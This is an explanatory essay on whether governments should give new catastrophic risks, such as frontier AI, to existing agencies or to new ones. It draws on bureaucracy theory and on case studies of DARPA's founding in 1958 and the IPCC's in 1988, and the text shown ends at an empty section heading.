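# Why existing government agencies are slow to take on new catastrophic risks, and when new agencies do better

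## Why an existing agency may neglect a new risk, and what counts as success

Governments deal with dangers through agencies, such as a health ministry for epidemics, a regulator for reactors and a police bureau for terrorism. Sometimes a danger appears that no agency handles, or that several handle only a little. This was true of climate change in the 1980s and of the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in the early 2020s. Ministers and legislators can then add the danger to an existing agency's duties or create a new body for it. The choice matters most for catastrophic risks, which could kill very many people or do damage on a national scale or larger, because a state may get no chance to correct a slow start.

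Many people who work on new catastrophic risks believe that giving them to an existing agency fails and creating a new agency succeeds. A policy consultant who writes online as davekasten reached a cautious version of this view while reviewing James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a classic American study of how agencies behave. The consultant had long thought that a government should meet a new threat with the capabilities it already has, because speed matters. But the consultant came to think that if an existing agency's staff will fight the new task however much money comes with it, the government should perhaps first try to set up agencies whose people want the job. The review's model is the Office of Strategic Services, America's improvised intelligence service of the Second World War, and one example it gives of a new job is preparing for superintelligent computer programs. The consultant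 also acknowledges that Congress may resist creating a new agency even more than an old agency's staff resist a new task.

### Five arrangements

"Old agency or new agency" is too coarse a way to put the choice. Governments have at least five arrangements to pick from.

- An added mandate is a new duty for an existing agency, with no separate unit to carry it out. The US Social Security Administration, which paid old-age pensions, got one when Congress told it to run disability insurance as well.
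- A dedicated unit is an office with its own head and staff for one task, inside an existing ministry or agency, its host department.
- A stand-alone agency has its own head, budget and legal basis, and sits outside any department's chain of command. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one.
- A merged department puts several existing agencies under one new head. Congress assembled the Department of Homeland Security this way after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
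- A coordinating task force brings together officials who keep their posts in their own agencies. It has a chair, but few staff or powers of its own. American environmental questions often produce such groups, as Galston and McElvein note in *Institutional innovation* (2015), because they touch energy, farming and defence too.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a dedicated unit, as are most AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that test frontier AI and study its risks. These units were created as new bodies inside existing departments, so their record cannot show that new agencies do better than old ones. At most, it can show that a separate head and staff help, which is a weaker claim but easier to act on.

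### Mission and essence

If officials want to expand their agencies, as many people believe, the heads of existing agencies should compete for any new risk that brings money with it, not neglect it. The economist William Niskanen gave this view its academic form in 1971, arguing that officials pursue salary, perks, reputation and power, and that a larger budget helps them get all of these.

Agencies often do not try to expand their power. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the research, reports only mixed support for the theory that they do, and gives two examples of officials who declined power. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted before the Supreme Court, in a case decided in 2007, that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no authority to regulate tobacco, then reversed itself. The first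 example is weaker evidence because the environmental agency's own general counsel had taken the opposite view under President Clinton, so politics at the top may explain the refusal better than the agency's habits do.

In Wilson's explanation, statutes give agencies broad and sometimes contradictory goals, so the people doing the work decide in practice what the job is, based on the tasks they face every day, the skills they were hired for and the results they can see. When most of the staff share one view of the central task and take pride in it, the agency has a mission. That mission can be narrower than the agency's legal duties, and staff see a duty outside the mission as a distraction.

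Senior officials also have reasons to keep such duties out. Donald Kettl's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes Wilson's three layers of an agency: operators, who do the front-line work and shape the culture; managers, who handle the pressures between the front line and politics; and executives, who protect the agency's turf and autonomy. Protecting these can mean turning down growth. An unfamiliar task brings new critics, new legislative committees and rival agencies that claim the same work, and an executive who wants to avoid such conflicts may judge that the money is not worth it. Wilson therefore rejected budget-maximising theories altogether, and *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (John DiIulio, The Regulatory Review, 2012) quotes him as saying that agencies "are not billiard balls".

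davekasten's review describes Wilson's examples of agency staff resisting tasks that did not fit their agency's mission. Social Security staff had cheered longer opening hours, because these helped them get pensions to old people. Disability insurance required them to judge whether claimants were truly disabled, which was adversarial work, and deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. Officials at the Department of Agriculture tried to give up the food stamp program, which was about two thirds of the department's budget. FBI executives did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but could not solve drug trafficking. The review notes that Wilson collected examples but offered no theory of which tasks an agency's people will refuse. The resistance also did not always last, and Social Security still runs disability insurance. Mission explains delay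 and half-hearted work better than permanent failure, though when a danger moves fast, delay may be enough to make the agency's response fail.

Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, described something similar in foreign policy. His term for it in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* is "organizational essence", meaning the dominant group's view of the organisation's proper missions and capabilities. Halperin focuses on whoever holds the senior posts, whereas Wilson looks first at the daily work of the whole staff. In an air force run by pilots, flying combat aircraft is the essence and carrying the army's freight is a chore, even if the freight crews disagree. A government might therefore change an agency's essence by changing who gets promoted, but this would take a decade or more.

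A new organisation will not necessarily settle into the same habits as an existing one. Besley and Persson's *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance* models culture as spreading by socialisation, with the more successful attitudes in an organisation becoming more common over time. In the model, two organisations with the same technology and the same outside conditions can end up with different stable cultures. This gives some support to the idea that a fresh start is worth having, but it also means that a new organisation can develop a bad culture and keep it.

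### Effort moves to the task that superiors can measure

Mission and essence concern what officials care about, but a second mechanism affects even officials who care about everything the legislature asked for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks, some of which a superior can measure better than others.

The two-task case shows how it works. An official divides attention between task 1 and task 2, in amounts t₁ and t₂. Superiors cannot see attention, only a result for each task, which equals the attention plus random error. The errors are independent and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². The reward is a fixed sum b plus a₁ for each unit of the first result and a₂ for each unit of the second. Effort costs the official C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. If r stands for the official's dislike of risk, the whole package is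 worth

b + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²).

Moving one hour from task 2 to task 1 leaves the cost C unchanged and changes the reward by a₁ − a₂, so all the attention goes to task 1 whenever a₁ is larger than a₂. If the results of task 2 are mostly noise, a large a₂ would reward and punish luck, and the resulting loss, given by the last term, rises with σ₂². Sensible superiors therefore set a₂ close to zero. Even a small reward for task 1 then draws all effort away from task 2.

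Preparation for a rare disaster is among the hardest tasks to judge by results, because in almost every year no disaster happens, whether the preparation was excellent or absent.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, superiors can keep workers from neglecting an unmeasured task by paying a flat wage, restricting competing activities, or putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The last remedy is the main formal argument for a dedicated unit or a stand-alone agency. The model also implies that exactly one person should be responsible for each task, which is an argument against coordinating task forces.

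The model needs some adjustment to fit civil servants, because they already earn something close to a flat wage. Biber adjusts it in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). Congress and the president reward and punish whole agencies based on visible results, through hearings, budgets, appointments and jurisdiction. Biber predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is both hard to measure and in conflict with its other goals. If the new task makes the old ones easier, the staff have good reason to do it, and an added mandate may work well.

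Biber's main test is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told the service to manage its land for wildlife and recreation as well as timber and water, and in 1976 it added explicit duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. Yet logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had begun warning in the 1970s that felling old forest threatened the spotted owl, but the service was slow even to gather information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, the service's employees described it as heavily focused on timber.

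Biber raises a good objection: congressional committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber at the time, so perhaps the service was just responding to them. Biber answers with internal evidence that the service's professional outlook, its training of recruits and employees' beliefs about their colleagues all favoured timber. I doubt the case can completely separate political pressure from the service's own preferences, and the distinction may matter little for a new risk.

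 Either way, the people who gave the service its new duties did not get the work done.

Giving the task to a separate body removes the competition from older tasks, but it does not make the task any easier to measure. The staff of a new preparedness office still need something to show for the year, and they may drift towards whatever they can count, such as reports published or exercises held.

### A risk without a clientele

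Most established programmes have beneficiaries, such as pensioners and farmers, who notice a cut and whose organisations turn up when the legislature sets the budget. Disaster preparation benefits people who would otherwise die in an event that may never happen, and nobody can identify them in advance. But the firms or departments that would bear the cost of precautions usually know right away that they would.

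Even a service with daily users may lack effective support. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an excerpt from his 1989 book, Wilson describes an office in Massachusetts that issued driving licences and had queues running round the building. Shortening them would have cost money immediately, while the benefits were "dubious and postponed", and no legislator's career depended on them. If legislators have little reason to shorten a queue that voters stand in, they have even less reason to address a danger that voters have never seen. Galston and McElvein similarly argue that people rarely act against a crisis years or decades away unless they have had some foretaste of it.

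Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost £100 billion, and that spending £50 million a year on preparation would halve the loss. The expected loss without preparation is £1 billion a year, so preparation saves £500 million a year on average, ten times what it costs. It would still break even if the true chance were 0.1%, a tenth of the experts' estimate.

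Suppose the official who must find the £50 million a year serves for four years. The chance that the disaster does not occur in that time is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If it does not occur, funding the programme will have cost £200 million with no visible benefit, while cancelling it would have saved that money with no visible harm. It takes about 69 years for the disaster to become more likely than not to have happened. Even if it strikes during the official's term and the programme was funded, the public sees £50 billion of damage but not the £50 billion that preparation averted.

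Creating a new agency does not lengthen anyone's horizon, since its head may also serve only four years and the legislators who vote the money have short horizons in both cases. It does change what else the money could be used for. The head of a large department can spend it on other programmes, so £50 million of preparation is one of the easiest cuts to make, whereas in a dedicated unit that sum funds the whole office. This gives some reason to expect that a ring-fenced budget, which the host department cannot move to other uses, would matter as much as a new name and building.

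Those short horizons also make the historical record hard to interpret. Galston and McElvein list American institutions that were created after a crisis, from the Federal Reserve after a series of financial panics to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the crash of 2007–2008. New institutions tend to appear when attention and money are most plentiful. An existing agency given the same task at the same time might also have done well, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

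### The case for using what exists

An existing agency has staff, legal powers, secure buildings, and contacts with the people it must persuade or inspect. A new one has to acquire all of these, often while the danger grows. Much of what slows an existing agency also slows a new one. Wilson points out that Congress sets how many people a federal agency may hire and what it may pay them, that other offices control how it selects and dismisses them, and that it must buy much of what it uses through formal bidding. An existing agency has whole departments of people who know these rules, while a new one must follow them from its first day unless a sponsor, meaning a senior politician or official who protects it, wins it exemptions.

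Some tasks are also hard to divide among agencies. Biber gives the example of public land. If separate agencies managed logging, mining and recreation on the same hillside, a fourth would have to settle their disputes, and it would face the original problem of balancing goals. A body for AI risks could run into the same difficulty, since the models that might help someone make a weapon are also used to write software and answer medical questions. Biber describes an alternative in which the old agency keeps the task and a second agency with a different mission comments on its decisions or can block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has such a role when other agencies' projects might wipe out an endangered species. This arrangement works better than simply urging the old agency to change, but it leads to delay and lawsuits.

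The political scientist Terry Moe has a more fundamental objection to the faith in new agencies. According to Wikisum's notes, his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* starts from the claim that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". Its structure comes out of a fight between interest groups. The groups that want the agency know that their opponents may hold power later, so they protect it with detailed rules and limits on political control, even where this makes it clumsier. The opponents want the agency to fail, and they are usually strong enough to demand concessions such as appeals, delays and divided authority. Presidents then add controls of their own. Moe's examples are regulators from around 1970, including the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, where business groups won a fragmented structure that hampered enforcement. The initial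 bargains tend to outlast later ones, so an agency that starts weak may stay weak.

How far Moe's argument applies depends on the agency's powers and the system of government. Moe's agencies could impose costs on organised industries, while a research office or testing laboratory with no power to forbid anything gives opponents less to fight about. Moe also describes a system in which Congress and the president share control of agency structure, whereas a British minister can set up a unit inside a department without a statute. Howell and Lewis (2002) show that when American presidents cannot persuade Congress to build an agency they want, they can and often do create one on their own. Such an agency avoids bargaining in the legislature, but it lacks a statutory footing, meaning an existence and powers set by an act of the legislature, so the next president can close it.

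Moe's account implies that existing agencies are in one respect no better off than new ones, because they came out of similar political fights. An existing agency that takes on a new risk has a structure that opponents helped design, for reasons unrelated to that risk.

### Five measures of success

A new agency can look successful in its first year just because it has been set up and has a famous director. Five measures give a better comparison with an existing agency that took on the same kind of task.

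| Measure | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months from the government's decision to the first skilled hires and the first useful output | A quick report may contain little new work |
| Staff and budget | Number of specialists, and money actually available | Large totals may cover other duties |
| Access | Whether the body can see the sites, data or products of the parties it oversees | Voluntary access can end when findings become unwelcome |
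| Effect on decisions | Something a government or company did differently because of the body's work | The decision might have gone the same way anyway |
| Survival | Whether the task, staff and powers outlast the founders | A body can survive after its work has stopped mattering |

The first two are the easiest to count and the fourth is the hardest. Anyone judging these bodies therefore faces the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and a comparison that relied on headcounts and launch dates would favour new agencies for the wrong reason. Effect on decisions deserves the most weight, even where the evidence for it is thin. Access and effect on decisions together also show whether a body has all the capacity its task requires (skilled staff, money, information and authority) or only part of it.

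Galston and McElvein argue that policies last longer when a government gives them their own institution, as Franklin Roosevelt often did. But agencies can also disappear. Lewis, in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, lists the Office of Technology Assessment and the Bureau of Mines among those that did, and describes how the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was absorbed into the State Department in 1999. The Office of Strategic Services lasted from 1942 until President Truman dissolved it in 1945. Some of its staff and methods later reached the CIA, so part of an agency's capacity can survive its closure.

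## DARPA, 1958: a new agency inside the Pentagon

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, opened in the Pentagon in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. It took the name DARPA in 1972, and at least five later research agencies in the United States and Britain have followed its model. It is known mostly for its work in computing, because it funded the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. In its early years, two programmes related to nuclear war, one on missile defence and one on detecting nuclear tests, kept the agency going after it lost most of the work the government had created it to do.

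### Three services that all wanted space

Unlike the agencies in James Q. Wilson's examples, which shunned tasks outside their mission, all three American armed services wanted responsibility for space. The navy saw space above the oceans as an extension of the waters it already patrolled, and army officers spoke of the moon as high ground to be taken. Each service developed advanced weapons, hoping that whoever invented a system would get to operate it. The army and the air force were therefore building very similar missiles, Jupiter and Thor, and the outgoing defense secretary had not chosen between them.

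The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Neil McElroy, a soap company executive with no experience of government, took office as defense secretary five days later. The quickest American response came from an existing organisation, the army, which already had the rocket and the engineers and needed only permission. President Eisenhower told the Pentagon within days to make the army's Redstone rocket ready, and the army put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, a week before ARPA existed.

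McElroy had to decide what to do about everything after that. The navy proposed a joint body of the three services, but an earlier one for nuclear weapons had suffered from constant bickering. The Pentagon's director of guided missiles offered to coordinate the work, but officials in such posts had never managed to do more than coordinate. One former assistant secretary testified that the services had refused even to give him information about individual projects. McElroy preferred a research agency that would report to him. He wanted it to stop duplicate space projects and to pursue research that the services were unwilling to do or opposed. He hoped to pay for its projects out of the services' budgets, but the services would not change their spending plans to make room for them, and Congress soon funded the agency separately.

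On 6 November McElroy asked the department's lawyer whether he could create such an agency without new legislation, and the lawyer said yes. McElroy announced the plan to Congress on 20 November and sent the services a draft charter the next day. They replied within two days that they could accept an agency that "directed" projects, but not one that managed or operated them, and most wanted it confined to satellites and missile defence. James Douglas, the air force secretary, argued that the service that would use a weapon should control its development from the start, and that the law reserved research and purchasing for the services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally dissented in December. While McElroy was in Europe that month, the air force set up its own directorate for space and missile defence, which he then forced it to withdraw.

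Eisenhower, a former general who was furious about rivalry between the services, backed McElroy in the State of the Union address in January. The agency probably could not have survived without his support. In Congress, Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought McElroy was bypassing the committee and disputed his authority to create the agency. He and McElroy settled on a law that authorised "the Secretary of Defense or his designee" to carry out advanced projects and did not mention ARPA. McElroy created the agency by a directive of 7 February 1958, so a later secretary could have closed it with another directive. Having a powerful sponsor and almost no statutory basis was one reason ARPA could start so soon.

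### From Sputnik to the first contracts

When Roy Johnson, a vice-president of General Electric, arrived as director, he had an office, a secretary and a borrowed administrator. ARPA had about $50 million for the rest of the financial year, which ended in June 1958, and asked for $520 million for the next. Officials had chosen the half-billion figure more or less arbitrarily, and Congress approved it. Some of the money was for the armed services' existing projects, including $57.7 million for an army missile that ARPA passed back.

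Eisenhower approved the first group of space projects on 24 March, less than six months after Sputnik and about six weeks after the directive. This was fast, but ARPA deserves slightly less credit for it because the armed services had already begun most of the early satellite and rocket work. Newly commissioned research took longer. Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to measure radar echoes from objects re-entering the atmosphere, under an ARPA order that took effect on 1 October 1958. That was almost a year after Sputnik and about eight months after ARPA opened.

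Hiring was the main obstacle, because good scientists would not come for civil service pay. ARPA avoided the pay scale by having the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, employ them. They came mostly from industry, usually for a year or two, and worked in ARPA's offices. Eight had started by 1 May and about 25 by the middle of the year. The headquarters had about 70 professional staff by June 1959 and rarely grew much beyond that.

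The arrangement brought in people who understood rockets and radar, but it also let staff on loan from contractors help decide which contractors got money. In response, ARPA added a contract review board and then a technical division of government employees. The problem returned when Johnson left in November 1959. His chosen successor, the physicist Charles Critchfield, wanted to keep his salary from an aircraft company that held ARPA contracts. Members of Congress objected, Critchfield withdrew, and the agency had no permanent director for over a month.

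### Losing space

By then ARPA had lost most of its original work. Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to explore space, and NASA took over the scientific satellites in October 1958. Johnson had told Congress in May that letting civilians limit the military uses of space could be disastrous. This put him at odds with the president and the White House science advisers, who had doubted from the start that someone without technical training should run ARPA.

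In 1958 Congress also created the post of director of defense research and engineering, with authority over research in the whole department. Herbert York, who had been ARPA's chief scientist, took the job. York saw no military need for much of what Johnson wanted, including large rockets and crewed spacecraft. In September 1959 McElroy gave the reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites to the air force, the navigation satellites to the navy and the communications satellites to the army. Saturn, the large rocket that ARPA had started, went to NASA. DARPA's *History and Timeline* describes the rocket programmes of those first months as long-lived and far-reaching, but other agencies got most of the use out of them.

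ARPA's budget fell to a little over $200 million by the 1961 financial year. Some of its own staff thought it should close. McElroy was leaving, his deputy had died, and their successors were less attached to the agency. On 30 December 1959, less than two years after ARPA opened, a new directive put it under York's office, so it no longer reported directly to the defense secretary.

The defeat seems to have improved the agency. Before he left, Johnson sent McElroy a paper recommending that ARPA concentrate on earlier research and hand projects to the services once it had shown they were feasible. An air force reservist who had studied the agency that summer gave similar advice, and suggested that it choose not to grow. Otherwise every successful project would get more expensive, involve ARPA in fights over who would operate it, and leave less money for new ideas. Van Atta, in *Fifty Years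 of Innovation and Discovery*, quotes York's later view that losing the space programmes "left room for all the other things" the agency did, including the internet. York was not neutral, since he had helped to take those programmes away, but the budget arithmetic supports his view.

### Defender and Vela

Project Defender, which worked on defence against ballistic missiles, became ARPA's largest programme of the 1960s. McElroy had put missile defence in ARPA partly to keep the air force from building a rival to the army's system, Nike-Zeus. Johnson soon judged that Zeus was too close to production for a research agency and returned it to the army. ARPA kept the research on problems that Zeus had not solved.

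The hardest problem was telling a warhead from a decoy. Above the atmosphere, a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow much the same path, so a radar may detect dozens of similar objects. When they enter the atmosphere, drag slows the lighter ones more. The defender can use this difference only if the radar can track all the objects at once and a computer can pick out the warhead in about a minute, while an interceptor still has time to reach it. ARPA paid for measurements of re-entering objects, for new computers and interceptors, and for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish.

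The army and air force had plenty of money for missile defence, but they had reasons to avoid these questions. Whichever service had a system ready first stood to win the mission, and doubts about whether its system would work could only delay it. A panel of White House science advisers warned in April 1958 that there were many reasons to question whether missile defence would ever be useful, and feared that the services would gloss over the hardest problems. The panel's chairman later directed the scientists working on missile defence for ARPA. The agency also studied how American missiles could get past Soviet defences, so the same people learned about both attack and defence. Their findings on decoys counted heavily against Zeus, which the United States never deployed. This is the best evidence in ARPA's early record that a separate unit can do work that an existing agency would not.

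ARPA took on Vela, a programme to detect nuclear tests, in 1959. Vela included satellites and ground instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and seismic research on underground tests. Van Atta credits it with monitoring that supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground. The first Vela satellites were launched in October 1963, a few days after the treaty came into force, so the negotiators had research and a launch schedule but no working system. Vela probably made the treaty easier to accept, but nobody can say whether the governments would have signed without it.

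The same freedom could also produce bad work. Project AGILE, which ARPA's deputy director William Godel proposed, supported the war in Vietnam for about a decade. *DARPA*, a history of the agency's first sixty years, calls much of it naive, poorly managed and "rife with amateurism", and blames a lack of oversight and a taste for quick fixes. Van Atta is kinder, and lists among the project's results early work on night vision and field tests that led to the M-16 rifle. Both accounts can be true. An agency with few layers of approval can start good and bad programmes equally quickly.

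### Which parts of the design date from 1958

Modern descriptions of the "DARPA model" mix features from different decades. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues identify its two main elements as administrative flexibility and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. Only administrative flexibility was clearly present at the start. Under McElroy's directive, the secretary assigned ARPA its projects, and the largest had White House backing.

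| Feature | In 1958 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the department | Director reported to the defense secretary | Under the research and engineering director from December 1959; a separate defence agency from 1972 |
| Technical staff | Scientists on loan for a year or two, on a non-profit's payroll | Programme managers on terms of a few years; special hiring authority from Congress in 1998 |
| Choice of projects | Mostly assignments from above | Programme managers propose and run their own |
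| Laboratories | None | None |
| Contracts | Mostly through the services' purchasing offices | More direct contracting, and from 1989 agreements outside the normal purchasing rules |

The scientists did have some freedom within their assignments. Those who planned Defender in 1958 divided the budget into eleven parts because their group would have eleven members, and a later director had to tidy up the sprawling programme that resulted. People such as J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who took charge of ARPA's computing research in 1962, had more freedom. Most computers were then calculating machines, but Licklider thought people should work with them interactively, and he funded researchers who could make this happen.

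ARPA had no laboratories by choice. In Johnson's first month, the Pentagon offered him the army's rocket team at Huntsville and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but he refused both after his chief administrator warned that running them would overwhelm the agency. Godel disagreed, arguing that "if you own real estate, they can't kill you". Without laboratories, ARPA lacked that protection, but it could stop work on a subject without having to close a facility.

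It could work this way only because the services had their own purchasing offices and laboratories. ARPA chose a project, set its aims and sent the money with an order to a service office, which negotiated the contract and often supervised the technical work. McElroy insisted that ARPA deal directly with these offices instead of going through each service's headquarters. ARPA therefore relied for much of its capacity on the services, which had tried to stop its creation. A small agency without such support would have needed years to build the same capacity.

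### The copies

The first well-known copy of ARPA, HSARPA, did badly. Congress created it in 2002 as a research agency for the new Department of Homeland Security. It began with more legal backing than ARPA had: a statute that named it, DARPA's special hiring rules, and authority for a $500 million research fund in its first year. But its director reported to an under secretary instead of the head of the department. Another office in the same research directorate planned the programmes and budgets, while HSARPA mostly ran contracts with outside firms and universities. The fund never received close to the authorised sum. A reorganisation in 2006 gave most of the research to divisions organised by subject and left HSARPA with a small programme of riskier projects.

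HSARPA therefore had the name and the legal powers but did not control its agenda or its money. That is probably the main reason it did badly, but a better-designed agency might have struggled there too, because the host department was new and disorganised and the agencies inside it wanted equipment they could use soon.

Other copies have done better, at least at surviving. IARPA, which began work in 2007, serves the American intelligence agencies but sits outside all of them, under the director of national intelligence. Outsiders can see little of what those agencies do with its results. ARPA-E works on energy, and its director reports to the energy secretary. Congress authorised it in 2007, but it had no significant funding until the 2009 economic stimulus provided $400 million. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed to abolish it, but Congress kept funding it, a kind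 of protection ARPA could not have counted on in 1959.

ARPA-H, a health agency modelled on ARPA, started in 2022 with $1 billion. It sits inside the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but its director reports to the health secretary. This lets it draw on the NIH's expertise without the NIH setting its agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is closer to a stand-alone agency. Ministers announced £800 million for it in March 2020, Parliament passed its act in February 2022, and it launched in January 2023. The act prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARPA took four months to create and ARIA nearly three years, and much of the difference came from the need to pass a statute. Both ARIA and ARPA-H are too young for their research to be judged fairly, since the ARPANET came more than a decade after Sputnik.

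### Research for a customer

DARPA's record may be a poor guide for agencies that inspect reactors or enforce safety rules, because DARPA regulates nobody. It pays for research on behalf of a department that buys weapons. Azoulay and colleagues also limit where the model fits. They recommend it for mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies, where small efforts may lead to rapid gains, and in fields where the existing system of innovation works poorly.

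The military was a less willing customer than this suggests. The services fought ARPA's creation, and Van Atta describes military users who ignored or delayed its results because new technology would disrupt their operations. Drones took more than a decade to go from DARPA demonstrations to military use, and even then they needed special attention from the defense secretary's office. Douglas had a point when he warned in 1957 about separating research from its users. Still, an unenthusiastic general is easier to deal with than a company that stands to lose money from an inspector's findings, and a defense secretary can order the general to cooperate.

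Vela and Defender were the ARPA programs most like oversight. Vela built instruments to monitor a government that would not admit inspectors, and Defender tested the claims of people trying to sell the Pentagon weapons. Both suggest that a small unit with good technical staff can establish facts that interested parties would prefer not to have examined. Neither shows how such a unit could get access to a private company's work without the company's consent. ARPA seldom faced this problem because firms hoping for contracts brought it their ideas, sometimes in seven or eight presentations a day.

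## The IPCC, 1988: a new panel run by governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on climate change for the world's governments. Two United Nations agencies founded it in 1988: the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), through which national weather services cooperate, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its members are states, whose delegates choose the subjects of its reports, elect its leaders and approve its summaries line by line. A defense secretary could overrule the armed services when they opposed ARPA, but nobody could overrule the governments that would have to act on climate change, so the founders gave those governments control of the panel.

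The IPCC was the second new international body in two years to take on climate change. The first, a group of independent experts, achieved very little.

### Six experts with no money

In October 1985 WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions held a conference of scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists attended as individuals, and most came from rich countries. They agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. According to the International Science Council, the successor to one of the sponsors, they also warned that people planning long-term investments could no longer assume a stable climate. They asked for a small task force that could, if necessary, start work towards a treaty.

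The three sponsors responded in July 1986 by setting up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, to which each nominated two experts. Its eminent members included the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who later became the IPCC's first chairman, and Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling. But *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes a group with no budget and no defined set of questions. Bolin recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared the six members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

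A private foundation eventually paid for two workshops in 1987, but many of the group's members had little control over them. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade, a threshold that, in Agrawala's view, the science could not support. The group last met in 1990. It failed because it lacked money and nobody was obliged to listen to it. Slowness and a lack of expertise don't explain the failure, since its sponsors had set it up within nine months of Villach and chosen excellent people.

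### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental panel

UNEP took climate change seriously. Its director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another one on climate. After the Villach conference, he wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. The letter went to a board of officials from several American agencies, who disagreed about almost everything in it.

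The Energy Department objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. It also resented the Villach meetings for competing with its own climate assessment for the same scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first. The Reagan White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive, and more study would delay a decision. All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Americans also distrusted Tolba, who had alienated some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and proposed that UNEP share the new body with WMO.

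This resembles Terry Moe's account of agencies whose opponents help to design them. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin thinks one likely American motive was to keep control of any discussion of cutting emissions. An American official chaired the panel's first working group on policy responses, and the United States used the position to argue that no urgent action was needed. But Skodvin also suggests that this group protected the scientists, because it gave governments a place to bargain when they had no other forum.

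Bolin, by contrast, wanted governments involved because many countries, especially poorer ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and officials.

WMO's Executive Council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism in 1987 (Skodvin dates its resolution to May and Agrawala to June). That was a year before the June 1988 Toronto conference, where participants called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The dates therefore do not fit the popular account, also found in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, that governments created the panel in reaction to Toronto. Officials may well have feared outspoken independent scientists, but if so, they already had reason to after the Villach meeting.

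WMO invited governments to join on 25 March 1988, and the panel held its first session that November. It approved its first assessment report at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, a little over three years after the resolution and 21 months after the first session. ARPA had opened only four months after Sputnik, but McElroy could set it up without inviting dozens of countries to join.

An attempt at a climate treaty in 1986 would probably have failed with or without a new panel. Agrawala thinks the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science of ozone when governments signed the first ozone treaty that year. On that view, the panel gave the White House the delay it wanted. But influential governments already supported the ozone treaty, and no such coalition existed for climate, where a serious response might require rebuilding whole energy systems.

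### How the panel produces a report

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three working groups, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways to reduce emissions. Governments and international organisations nominate authors, and the leaders of each working group choose among the nominees. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes three rounds of review: experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments on a second, and governments on the final one. The reviews are far larger than a journal's. In the mid-1990s, about 700 experts from 58 countries commented on the impacts group's chapters alone.

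Each working group then holds a session where government delegates approve its *Summary for Policymakers* line by line, with consensus required on every sentence. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can object if a proposed wording contradicts the evidence. Governments give the full report a weaker form of consent, called acceptance. They agree that it is comprehensive and balanced, but they do not negotiate its sentences.

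The IPCC's staff is tiny. Agrawala counted fewer than eight professionals in 1997 across the secretariat and all the working groups. WMO houses the secretariat in Geneva and receives 300,000 Swiss francs a year from the panel for administrative support. According to a fundraising paper from the IPCC (2026), the panel spent 6.9 million francs in 2025, and most of its money helps people from poorer countries attend meetings. Governments contributed 3.8 million that year, and reserves fell to 14.7 million. If contributions stay at that level and the panel works as planned, its money will run out by the end of 2028, before it finishes the current assessment. The savings listed in the paper include leaving one junior post vacant.

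The United States did more than any other country to create the panel and has now withdrawn from it. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes part of a roughly 30% fall in the trust fund to the loss of American money. PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that an official told delegates the panel had received just 19% of its approved 2026 budget by the middle of the year. The trust fund is ring-fenced for the panel's work, but this gives little protection when no government has to pay into it.

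### What governments' approval gains and costs

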